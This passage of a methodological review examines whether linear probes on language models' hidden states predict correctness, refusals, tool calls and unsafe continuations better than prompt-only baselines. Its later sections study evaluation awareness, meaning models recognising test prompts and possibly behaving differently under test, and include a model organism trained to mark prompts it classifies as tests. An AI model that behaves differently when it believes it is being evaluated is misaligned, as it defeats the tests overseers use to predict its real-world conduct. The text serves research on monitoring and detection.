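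The result often depends on the choice of baseline. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent, and reports that probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the model reasons but by much more afterwards. In mathematics, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a linear probe beat both baselines by a wide margin for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same kind of questions, the linear probe reached only 0.68, lower than the 0.73 for length alone.

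A stronger baseline replaces word counts with a question embedding, a vector from a separate model, such as sBERT, trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. If a probe beats a baseline built on a good embedding, neither the question's vocabulary nor its general meaning is likely to explain the probe's success, at least as far as the embedding captures them.

Researchers can also hold the topic fixed. *CG-Probes* (2026), which uses questions from hospital patients, pairs each question with a higher-graded variant on the same topic and assigns each cluster of topics to just one of the training, validation and test sets. This controls for the topics the researchers identified, but within a topic, a question about a famous person may still be easier than one about an obscure person.

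Comparing two separate scores is a roundabout way to find out whether a state adds anything. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe a more direct method, *conditional probing*, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2021. One predictor gets the baseline's features B, and another gets B together with the hidden state h. The usable information that the state adds is

H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

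In the geography and film example, knowing the topic reduces the uncertainty about success from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and the topic-only probe would not reduce it further.

### Trivia, birth years and sums

Another control is to train the probe on one dataset and test it on another, where cues specific to the first should stop working. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues combined this control with a question embedding. They tested six open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B. Each prompt contained three worked examples and a question, and the probe used the hidden state at the question's last token.

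They computed the difference-of-means direction from TriviaQA, a set of about 60,000 trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For the baseline, they turned each question into 3,072 numbers with an embedding model from OpenAI. They then trained a logistic regression on the TriviaQA embeddings to predict each model's successes. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

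| Test dataset | What the questions ask | Probe | Question embedding | Models for which the probe did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | general trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 1 of 6 |
| Notable People | year of birth | 0.75 | 0.66 | 6 of 6 |
| Cities | which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 6 of 6 |
| Medals | which country won an Olympic event | 0.66 | 0.61 | 5 of 6 |
| Math operations | simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 6 of 6 |
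| GSM8K | word problems with several steps | 0.56 | 0.57 | 2 of 6 |

On TriviaQA itself, Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the six models for which the probe predicted better than a baseline that used only the question. When the researchers replaced the baseline's logistic regression with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, the baseline beat the probe for all six models, by between 0.03 and 0.11.

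Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give more weight to the other datasets. They think the embedding baseline relied on accidental features of trivia questions, while the probe picked up a genuine signal of the model's own competence. The results support the claim about the baseline better than the claim about the probe, because the two predictors differed in formula as well as input. The probe's difference of means has less freedom to fit the peculiarities of TriviaQA than the baseline's logistic regression. XGBoost, which has more freedom than either, scored higher than logistic regression on TriviaQA but lower on birth years, cities, medals and GSM8K, for every model. Some of the probe's advantage on new datasets may therefore come from its simple formula. Applying the same formula to the question embeddings would show how much.

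A signal that transfers between tasks may also reflect the question more than the model. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest probe scores. A measure of how famous a name is would carry over from trivia to birth years and cities, and it would be much the same for any model. On the sums, the embedding baseline scored below chance, so it was easy to beat. The number of digits would have been a more obvious predictor to compare the probe with.

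The trivia direction scored only between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K. Choosing the layer to suit GSM8K raised the best of the six scores only to 0.68. A direction trained on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the low scores reflect poor transfer and do not show that the hidden states lack a signal about mathematics. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, with Cities and Notable People as the main exception. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues infer that some of these directions capture dataset-specific cues rather than correctness.

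### Taking a confound out of the hidden state

The AUROC of 0.881 that Di Cicco reports for predicting whether Qwen3-4B's code will pass its tests has a single prompt baseline beside it, the length of the prompt. A logistic regression on the number of tokens reached 0.657, and three non-linear models did no better. Di Cicco also removed length from the hidden state by *residualisation*. Using the training tasks, this method fits a straight line that predicts each of the 2,560 entries from the prompt's length. It then subtracts the prediction:

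residual entry = entry − (a + b × prompt length)

A probe on the residuals still had an AUROC of 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length, but any remaining effects could hardly explain this result, since no model using length alone scored above 0.657.

It is also a weak baseline. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, which sorts them into easy, medium and hard. Di Cicco gives no pass rates by tier, but suppose the tiers were equal in size and the model passed 80%, 35% and 5% of their tasks. The overall pass rate would be 40%, as it was in Di Cicco's data, and a predictor that knew only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.85. In that case, a probe could score almost that well by detecting a rough level of difficulty that a programmer might judge from the task description.

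Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same benchmark with other models and a more lenient label, whether at least one of five attempts passed. Length predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64, similar to the result in Di Cicco's study. The TF-IDF classifier reached up to 0.86, close to the best linear probe's 0.91, and it beat the linear probe for at least one model. The comparison of 0.881 with 0.657 therefore probably overstates the hidden state's advantage over the prompt.

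Residualisation can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). All 250 deductive problems came from the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark, all 250 inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and all 250 abductive ones from αNLI. A linear probe at the last prompt token, in layer 32 of 40, identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

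Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each entry of the state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the predictions. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format accounts for all of the original separation.

The drop to chance was inevitable, and would have happened even if the model represented deduction perfectly. Each kind of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, so source and kind of reasoning are the same variable, as Sahoo and colleagues point out when a probe for the source also scores 100%. Regressing the source out of the states subtracts each benchmark's average state, apart from a small remainder left by the ridge regression they used. Deductive, inductive and abductive problems then all have the same average, so a logistic regression fits the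 training data best with all its weights at zero and can only guess.

Two of their other checks don't settle the question either. In the first, they report 33.3% accuracy for a predictor that uses only the number of options. But αNLI is the only benchmark with two options instead of four, so labelling its problems abductive and all others deductive would be right 66.7% of the time. In the second, they kept only the two four-option benchmarks, and the probe remained nearly perfect. The number of options therefore can't be the full explanation, but the two benchmarks still differ in vocabulary and subject matter as well as in the intended kind of reasoning.

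The experiment shows that perfect accuracy in this design is not evidence that the model represents reasoning type. It leaves open whether the model does, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Determining whether the probe detects source or reasoning type would require data in which the two vary independently, such as deductive and abductive questions about the same passages in the same format. Researchers could also use several benchmarks for each type and test the probe on ones it wasn't trained on. Di Cicco's version of the method could give an informative answer because both long and short prompts included passes and failures.

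### Hard for any model or hard for this one

Even a probe that beats every text classifier might be detecting how obscure a fact is in general. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) present data that give reason to take this possibility seriously. They collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, wrote a question about each in Arabic and in English, and had five open models answer every question eight times. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, unknown if fewer than 25% were, and weak otherwise.

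For three of the models, they trained linear probes at the last prompt token. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. The test used 5,000 facts per model, half known and half that the model had got wrong all eight times. This made it easier than the definitions suggest, because leaving out the middling cases (the weak facts and those with one right answer in eight) raises the AUROC that any predictor can reach. The even split is also far from the full collection, where between 67% and 93% of the questions in a language are unknown to each model.

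The study's baselines are question length, which reaches an AUROC of at most 0.58, and the popularity of the Wikipedia article, which reaches at most 0.60. Matching known and unknown questions for length lowered the probe's score for Gemma-4-31B from 0.890 to 0.831. Each group has equal numbers of Arabic and English questions, so the probe cannot succeed by detecting the language. A probe on the state before the first layer scored about 0.5, but this control could not have failed, because at the last position that state is the vector for the chat format's closing marker, which is the same for every question. Aijaz and colleagues do not report comparing the probe with a text classifier or question embedding, and they report no comparison within the 13 subject areas that the facts cover.

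Their comparison of models shows why a stronger baseline matters. They measured the overlap between two models' unknown facts as the number unknown to both divided by the number unknown to either. Between models from different families, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. The sets of unknown facts are larger, so they overlap more by chance. Relative to chance, the known facts overlap more, so models share some of their knowledge too. When one model did not know a fact, the other did not know it either in 76% to 99% of cases, which is 4 to 22 percentage points higher than the share of all facts the second model did not know.

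A predictor with no access to a model can therefore learn a good deal about which facts it doesn't know from which facts another model doesn't know. A probe that measured general obscurity might separate known from unknown facts for all these models. A direct test would train a probe on one model's hidden states to predict another model's failures. If it did as well as a probe trained on the second model's own states, the signal would not be specific to the second model.

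Lugoloobi and colleagues made a related comparison for mathematics, with people in place of a second model. They used about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty researchers had estimated from secondary school students' results. Linear probes on pre-generation states predicted a problem's difficulty for students better than the model's own success rate on it. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

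Yet the probes did pick up something specific to the model. At all three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did. This comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the ratings were not based on the model's results. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the model's success rates had the same advantage as the probe, but the linear probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.19 in rank correlation for each of the five combinations of model and setting. That is a fair test of whether the probes find more than the words of the problem reveal, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not run the harder test, against a classifier trained on the same success rates with another capable model's embeddings.

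## Recognising a situation, predicting a choice and predicting a correct answer

Researchers use the phrase "predicting behaviour" for probes with quite different labels. If a prompt asks who leads a certain country and lists four names, a probe might detect that the prompt looks like a test question, which is a property of the prompt. It might predict whether the model will answer or refuse, which is a choice the model is about to make. Or it might predict whether the answer will be correct, which depends on both the model and who leads the country.

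Some of these labels can change while the hidden state stays the same. If the leader resigned yesterday, the model's answer is now wrong, although the prompt, the hidden state and the answer haven't changed. If a user copies the question from a benchmark into an ordinary chat, a label that records the prompt's origin changes from "test" to "real use", although the model processes the same text. With greedy decoding, the model's choice can't change in this way, because the same prompt always leads to the same refusal or answer.

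A high AUROC for a property of the prompt means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can extract that property, or something correlated with it. This is not, by itself, evidence about what the model will do.

A model computes its choices from its own hidden states, so those states must contain some trace of each choice. Kazei makes this point about refusals. If refusals and answers begin with different words, the last-layer state before generation must distinguish them, because the logit of each possible first token is a weighted sum of that state's entries. A high AUROC is therefore expected from a probe on that state. It is more informative if the probe beats a good prompt baseline, or if the choice comes long after the state that the probe reads.

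Nothing comparable guarantees a signal for correctness, which Kazei describes as a relation between output and world that the model need not represent. A model could give the most plausible name for every question, with no difference in its hidden states between right and wrong answers. A high AUROC for correctness shows only that some feature of the state varies with whether the answer is right, such as the model's uncertainty or the fame of the people in the question.

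### Refusals, wrong answers and right answers in one benchmark

Tests of whether a model can tell what it does not know often mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. A correctness probe can then succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, addresses this confound by adding obscure questions about facts from before the cutoff, such as the question about Rod Steiger's Academy Award. These facts probably appeared in the training data, but the model often gets the questions wrong.

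The 784 questions cover well-known facts (143 questions), obscure facts (153) and events after the cutoff (488). Qwen3-1.7B got 62%, 33% and 20% of them right, respectively. It gave 235 correct answers and 402 wrong ones, and refused 147 times, always on questions about events after the cutoff. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations because they are fluent and confident.

Kazei compares every probe with four prompt baselines. The first is a TF-IDF classifier, and the second uses countable features of the question, such as its length, its capitalised words and the year it mentions. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff), which is in effect a person's estimate of the difficulty. All the probes use the hidden state at the last prompt position. Each margin is the best layer's accuracy minus the best baseline's, in percentage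 points, not a difference in AUROC.

| What the probe predicts for Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | Majority guess | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 549 | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff only | 393 | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |
| Correct or not, all questions | 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, pre-cutoff only | 296 | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
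| Correct or not, obscure only | 153 | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Whether the question is post-cutoff | 784 | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | +3.0 |

In the bottom row, the probe predicts a property of the prompt. It is 98% accurate, but a classifier that uses the year in the question is also almost perfect, so we learn little about the model from the probe's accuracy.

The probe that separates refusals from wrong answers has an AUROC of 0.944 and beats the text baselines by about four times the typical variation between test folds. It does so even among post-cutoff questions, where the cutoff cannot separate the two outcomes. The correctness probes beat the majority guess by 32 points on pre-cutoff questions. However, they beat a prompt baseline by 3 points or less, while accuracy typically varied by 3 to 6 points between folds.

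The contrast between refusal and correctness is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on the grader. When Kazei used labels from the stricter model with web search, the refusal probe's margin over the TF-IDF baseline fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8, making it the larger of the two. However, TF-IDF is not the strongest baseline for correctness, so the correctness margin overstates that probe's advantage.

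Results differed again on other models. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the refusal probe beat the best baseline by 16.3 points. On Llama 3.2 3B, from Meta, the margin was only 2.2 points, which is within the variation between folds. Llama refused 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, so the date in the question predicts nearly all of its refusals and the hidden state adds little.

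### A stronger correctness signal in Llama

Kazei also tested correctness probes on PopQA and TriviaQA, two larger sets of factual questions. Each test used 30 random samples with equal numbers of successes and failures. The average margins over the best prompt baseline, with the range over the 30 samples, were:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 (20.6 to 29.0) | +21.3 (19.5 to 22.9) |
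| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 (2.1 to 6.5) | +9.6 (5.1 to 13.8) |

Size does not seem to be the reason. Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model, had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA.

These tests count refusals as failures, and Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, compared with 2% for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's probe might therefore have been predicting Llama's choice to refuse rather than whether its answer would be correct. When Kazei excluded refusals, Llama's margins over the baselines fell only to 20.8 and 17.7 points, so most of the signal does separate right from wrong answers among the questions Llama tried to answer. A separate probe for Llama's refusals also beat the baselines, by 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 on TriviaQA.

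Llama's correctness probe also carried over between datasets. When trained on one of the three datasets and tested on another, it kept 81% of its advantage over the majority guess, which averaged 15.2 points instead of 18.9. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma, probes trained on another dataset did worse than the majority guess on average.

One explanation Kazei offers is a stage in Llama 3's training in which its developers generated refusals for questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly. Published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention no such stage. The explanation is plausible but untested. These model families differ in many other ways, so a test would need two versions of one model, one trained with that stage and one without. The baselines are also weaker than the question embeddings that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, although the Qwen probe outperformed the same baselines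 by much less.

### What the refusal direction changes

Qwen3-1.7B's refusals nearly always open with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei passed the refusal probe's weights through the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into logits, and the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". So the probe, which did best in the last layer, largely predicts the next word.

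The steering results fit this reading. Kazei added a refusal direction once, to the last layer's state at the last prompt position, and then let the model generate normally. The strength of the push is a fraction of the state's average length. With 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the results were:

| Strength of the push | Replies that open with a refusal word | Replies that are refusals |
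|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Pushing the hidden state almost always changed the opening of the reply, but most replies still went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without changing the hidden state, also produced refusals about a third of the time.

Pushing the model in the opposite direction at a strength of 1.2 removed the refusal openings from 30 refusals and turned 77% of the replies into wrong answers. Under the same push, 93% of a set of originally correct answers stayed correct. Suppressing refusals therefore revealed hardly any hidden knowledge. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens and that the rest depends on whether the model has the fact.

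Several quite different directions had this effect. One came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state using a few features from a large dictionary. Another came from directly maximising the probability of a refusal opening. These two and the probe's direction were 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each flipped the first word. Random pushes of the same length had no such effect as long as they were shorter than the hidden state. In Gemma, pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions.

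Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect. Few answers changed, and they were mostly on the same questions whichever way Kazei pushed. The model can begin its response to any question with a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact, and no single direction could supply the right fact for every question.

### Choices that come after the reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it acts, so a probe that reads its hidden states before it generates has to predict the action further in advance. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can predict if two such models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, will call a tool. Each prompt contains a user's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as a function that looks up the weather. The label is whether the model calls a tool after its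 reasoning.

The prompts come from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A tool call is the right response to about 57% of the When2Call prompts. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that the tools cannot help. The BFCL prompts come from two parts of that benchmark, one with simple requests that the tools can handle and one with requests that the tools do not match.

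Esakkiraja and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a model's choice from its hidden state just before the first reasoning token. The AUROC was above 0.90 for all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 for three. It was lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The choice predicted before the reasoning matched the one predicted at the end in more than 80% of cases.

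They interpret this as evidence that the models encode a choice before they deliberate in text. But the probe may instead be detecting whether a suitable tool is available, which is a property of the prompt. They report no baseline that predicts the choice from the prompt alone. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so the model has nothing to call, and in BFCL, whether the tools fit the request depends on which part of the benchmark the prompt comes from. Someone who compared each request with the tool descriptions could predict many of the calls without access to the model. A better test would use only prompts that require the same response, including some where the model calls a tool and some where it does not.

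The dip early in the reasoning is also hard to interpret. Each position has its own probe, and a state midway through a sentence that restates the user's request mainly helps predict the rest of that sentence. The model can still retrieve results from earlier positions through attention, so a weaker linear signal at one position does not mean the model had lost an earlier choice.

Steering gives the claim more support than the AUROC does. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models with the difference-of-means direction between pre-generation states before tool calls and before other responses. At the greatest strength, they changed this share of the choices:

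| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play a song, and the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model replies that it cannot play music. With the push, it concludes in its reasoning that it should set the volume to 100, and it does. But the researchers applied the direction throughout generation as well as to the prompt, so the flips do not show that the state before the first reasoning token determines the choice by itself.

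### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured separately whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one. They had four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if at least one of its ten answers was wrong, so this label depends on correctness. They then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether they chose to use it.

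The two labels often differed. Between 26.5% and 54.0% of a model's decisions did not match its need on 4,000 arithmetic problems, and between 30.8% and 41.8% did not on 817 factual questions. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator for only 25% of the arithmetic problems it could not reliably solve, and for 31% of those it could reliably solve.

Linear probes on hidden states near the end of the prompt could often predict whether the model needed a tool or whether it would call one. In the late layers, though, the two probes had nearly perpendicular directions. Cheng and colleagues describe a gap between knowing and doing, in which the model recognises its limits but fails to act on them.

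The result shows that a probe for one label can't replace a probe for the other. Saying that the model "knows" is a stronger claim. The arithmetic problems range from single additions to products of long numbers, so the number of digits and the operators would reveal much about which problems a model fails. On the factual questions, where difficulty is less visible, the probe for need worked well in far fewer layers and positions. The angle is also less striking than it sounds, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and for a model like Llama-3.2-3B the two labels are themselves nearly unrelated.

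*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a way to connect what a probe detects to what the model does. A linear probe on the hidden states at the last prompt position estimates whether the model needs a tool. The software then starts the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it needs a tool or that it can solve the problem directly, and the model continues from there. If models already acted fully on whatever this probe detects, adding the sentence would not change their behaviour.

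### When the domain is easier to read than the action

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi ask whether reading a model's internal states could give warning of harmful text or tool use before it happens. In one test, they began Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reply with an unsafe opening and read the state at the opening's last token. The model had not yet written anything itself, but the state already reflected the beginning of a reply, so it was not strictly a pre-generation state.

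Probes on this state identified the domain of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model did next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one domain and tested it on another, they found no gain in five of six pairings.

The same probe can have an AUROC of 0.80 and be only 5 points more accurate than the majority guess. If the scores in each group follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with this AUROC beats the majority guess by about 22 points when the two outcomes are equally common. When one outcome is three times as common as the other, the majority guess is right 75% of the time and the probe adds less than 5 points. The small gain may therefore partly reflect an uneven mix of outcomes. The failure to transfer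 is harder to dismiss. If unsafe continuations are more common in some domains than in others, a probe can score well by recognising the domain, as in the earlier example of film and geography questions, but this doesn't help in a domain it wasn't trained on.

A second test used a direction that perfectly separated Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from a fine-tuned version of it (AUROC 1.000). In 342 cases where a Qwen model continued an unsafe opening, the direction's score never crossed the warning threshold. So a direction can evidently distinguish two models without predicting what either is about to do.

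In a third test, on Gemma-3-27B-IT, two scenarios with the same beginning necessarily produced indistinguishable hidden states until the first word that differed, because each state depends only on the text up to its own position. This limits early warning for agents, whose actions often depend on web pages or tool results they have not yet received.

### Whether a prompt looks like a test

Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell test prompts from ordinary use and possibly respond to them differently, mixes all these labels. This ability matters because developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. A dataset can record where each prompt came from, and a reader can check whether the model mentions being tested, but neither directly shows whether the model treated a particular prompt as a test.

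In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with difference-of-means directions built from six training sets. They tested the directions on prompts labelled as testing or deployment, and the best direction for each training set had an AUROC between 0.642 and 0.829. They averaged the scores over all the prompt's tokens instead of using only the last one, but the model had still not written any reply.

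Nguyen and colleagues compare the direction they used in further experiments, which had an AUROC of 0.816, with three baselines: prompt length (0.584), the number of special characters (0.598) and random directions (0.517). They conclude that the probe detects meaningful features and not spurious ones, but these baselines are too weak to establish that. A TF-IDF classifier or a question embedding would have been a stronger baseline, since the two groups of prompts differ in content as well as length. They also chose the best of 80 layers on the same prompts that they used to report the AUROC, and the probe that reached 0.829 was trained on data from the same collection.

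In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined the same 400 prompts more closely. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and the deployment prompts are real requests from users. Surface form alone largely separates the two sets, and directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

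The wording of the training prompts mattered even more. Noël wrote six ways of presenting the same tasks as an evaluation and six ways of presenting them as ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, some combinations gave higher scores for larger models and others gave lower ones. Changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82.

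Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends for the different wordings were not just noise, because they largely reappeared when Noël split the test prompts into halves. Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between the models, so a single AUROC of this kind is a poor basis for saying that one model is more aware of tests than another.

Format is an obvious confound for probes that detect evaluation, because benchmark questions tend to have fixed layouts and lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the format of prompts separately from their origin, using probes on the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation, along with 94.5% of user requests that another model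 had rewritten in benchmark format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on how the probe classified them.

Those 94.5% are mistakes if the label records where the prompt came from. If the label records whether the prompt looks like a test, the probe was arguably right, because a request written as a multiple-choice question does look like one.

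Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of format and origin. It classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as evaluation, but all the conversational test prompts. Devbunova takes this to mean that the probe had learned the underlying concept. But the label still coincided with the source of the prompts, because all the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, came from ChatGPT users, while the test prompts came from three benchmarks and a dialogue dataset. A probe could succeed by telling these sources apart. The study of reasoning types by Sahoo and colleagues has the same problem.

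### From recognising a test to mentioning it

If a direction captures whether a model treats a prompt as a test, it should help predict when the model mentions being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked this prompt by prompt in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt described the user as real and the other described the user as an evaluator. The direction separated questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the last prompt position in every model's best layer.

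Next they had each model write three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. A language-model judge rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies got a 0. The rank correlation between probe score and rating stayed below 0.19 in absolute value in every layer of every model. For four of the models, the researchers also used a different judge with a scale from 0 to 100, and the correlation was at most 0.17.

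These correlations look negligible, but when nearly all ratings are zero, even a perfect predictor has a low correlation. If a share *p* of the replies gets a rating above zero, and one treats all such ratings as equal,

rank correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

For Qwen3-32B, *p* is about 5%, so the highest possible correlation is 0.39. The model's actual peak of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the association is reversed. For Nemotron3-49B, only 0.17% of ratings are above zero, so even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of 0.07.

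The comparison with random directions is better evidence that the link is weak. Heidari and colleagues found that the best random direction did at least as well as the probe for four of the six models. For Qwen3-32B, the best random direction reached 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.67. The states before such remarks seem to differ from the others in many ways, and the probe's direction is hardly better than an arbitrary one at detecting the difference.

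The second judge avoids the problem of rare ratings, since it gave 60% of the replies from Olmo3-32B a score above zero. The correlation of 0.17 for that model therefore really is low, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.60. But this judge also gives high scores to replies that don't explicitly mention evaluation. In a sample of 80 replies that it scored highly and the first judge scored 0, only four explicitly mentioned it, and most of the others contained reasoning about instructions or an assigned role.

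None of this contradicts the AUROC above 0.7, because a direction can separate two sources well and still be of little use within one of them. The AUROC came from comparing test questions with user chats, while the correlation measures how well the direction predicts which test questions prompt a remark.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its reply when it classifies a prompt as a test, which provides the missing label for every prompt. The marker appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 15% of replies to ordinary user chats. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. However, the marker mostly follows signs of an exam question. It appeared in only 5% of replies to the harmful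 requests in the HarmBench safety benchmark, unless the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation.

The best probe's median AUROC of 0.661, just before the reasoning began, conceals a wide spread:

| Prompts | AUROC of the best probe |
|---|---|
| WildChat, ordinary user chats | 0.794 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench, for measuring evaluation awareness | 0.512 |
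| Triggers, another evaluation-awareness set | 0.527 |

Even the 0.850 is weaker evidence than it seems, because every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The probe did no better than chance on the two sets aimed at evaluation awareness.

The researchers built the directions tested here on the original Qwen3.5-27B, without any information about the marker, and then applied them to the retrained model. The low scores show that these directions did not carry over reliably, but the retrained model's states may still contain a signal. A probe trained on the marker itself might do much better, but it would be predicting a choice, and it could succeed by detecting that the model is going to write a section sign.

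## Whether the probe finds more than the model says about itself

Asking a model about itself is simpler than training a probe, so a probe adds little if the model's own statements separate its right answers from its wrong ones just as well. Many studies report that probes separate them better, but most of these studies compare a probe trained on graded answers with the reply to a single question from a model that was not trained to answer it.

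### Kinds of self-report

A confidence stated before answering is the closest match for a pre-generation probe, since the model then has only the prompt to work from. Researchers can also ask for confidence after the answer, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where the model sees a question with its own earlier answer and picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. An explanation is text about why the model gave an answer, and it may not include a confidence estimate. A chain of thought is even less of a self-report, since a person or another model has to judge from it how sure the model is.

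Some similarly named measures are output probabilities rather than statements in words. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses two of these, P(IK) and P(True). P(IK) concerns whether the model knows the answer before giving one, and P(True) concerns whether a given answer is correct. Both come from the probabilities the model assigns to two option letters.

The result can depend on whether the model is asked for its confidence before or after it answers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked at both points. For two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics was 0.61 before the answer and 0.77 after. For five open models it was 0.59 and 0.62. Comparing a probe from one point with a statement from the other would mix the effect of timing with the difference between probe and statement.

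Kale also trained linear probes on the open models' hidden states at the last token of each confidence prompt, just before the model states its number:

| Questions | AUROC of confidence stated before answering | Probe's advantage before answering | Probe's advantage after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.61 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Logic | 0.56 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

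The middle columns compare a probe on the pre-generation state with a self-report based on the same prompt, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did in their study of trivia questions. The probe does modestly better.

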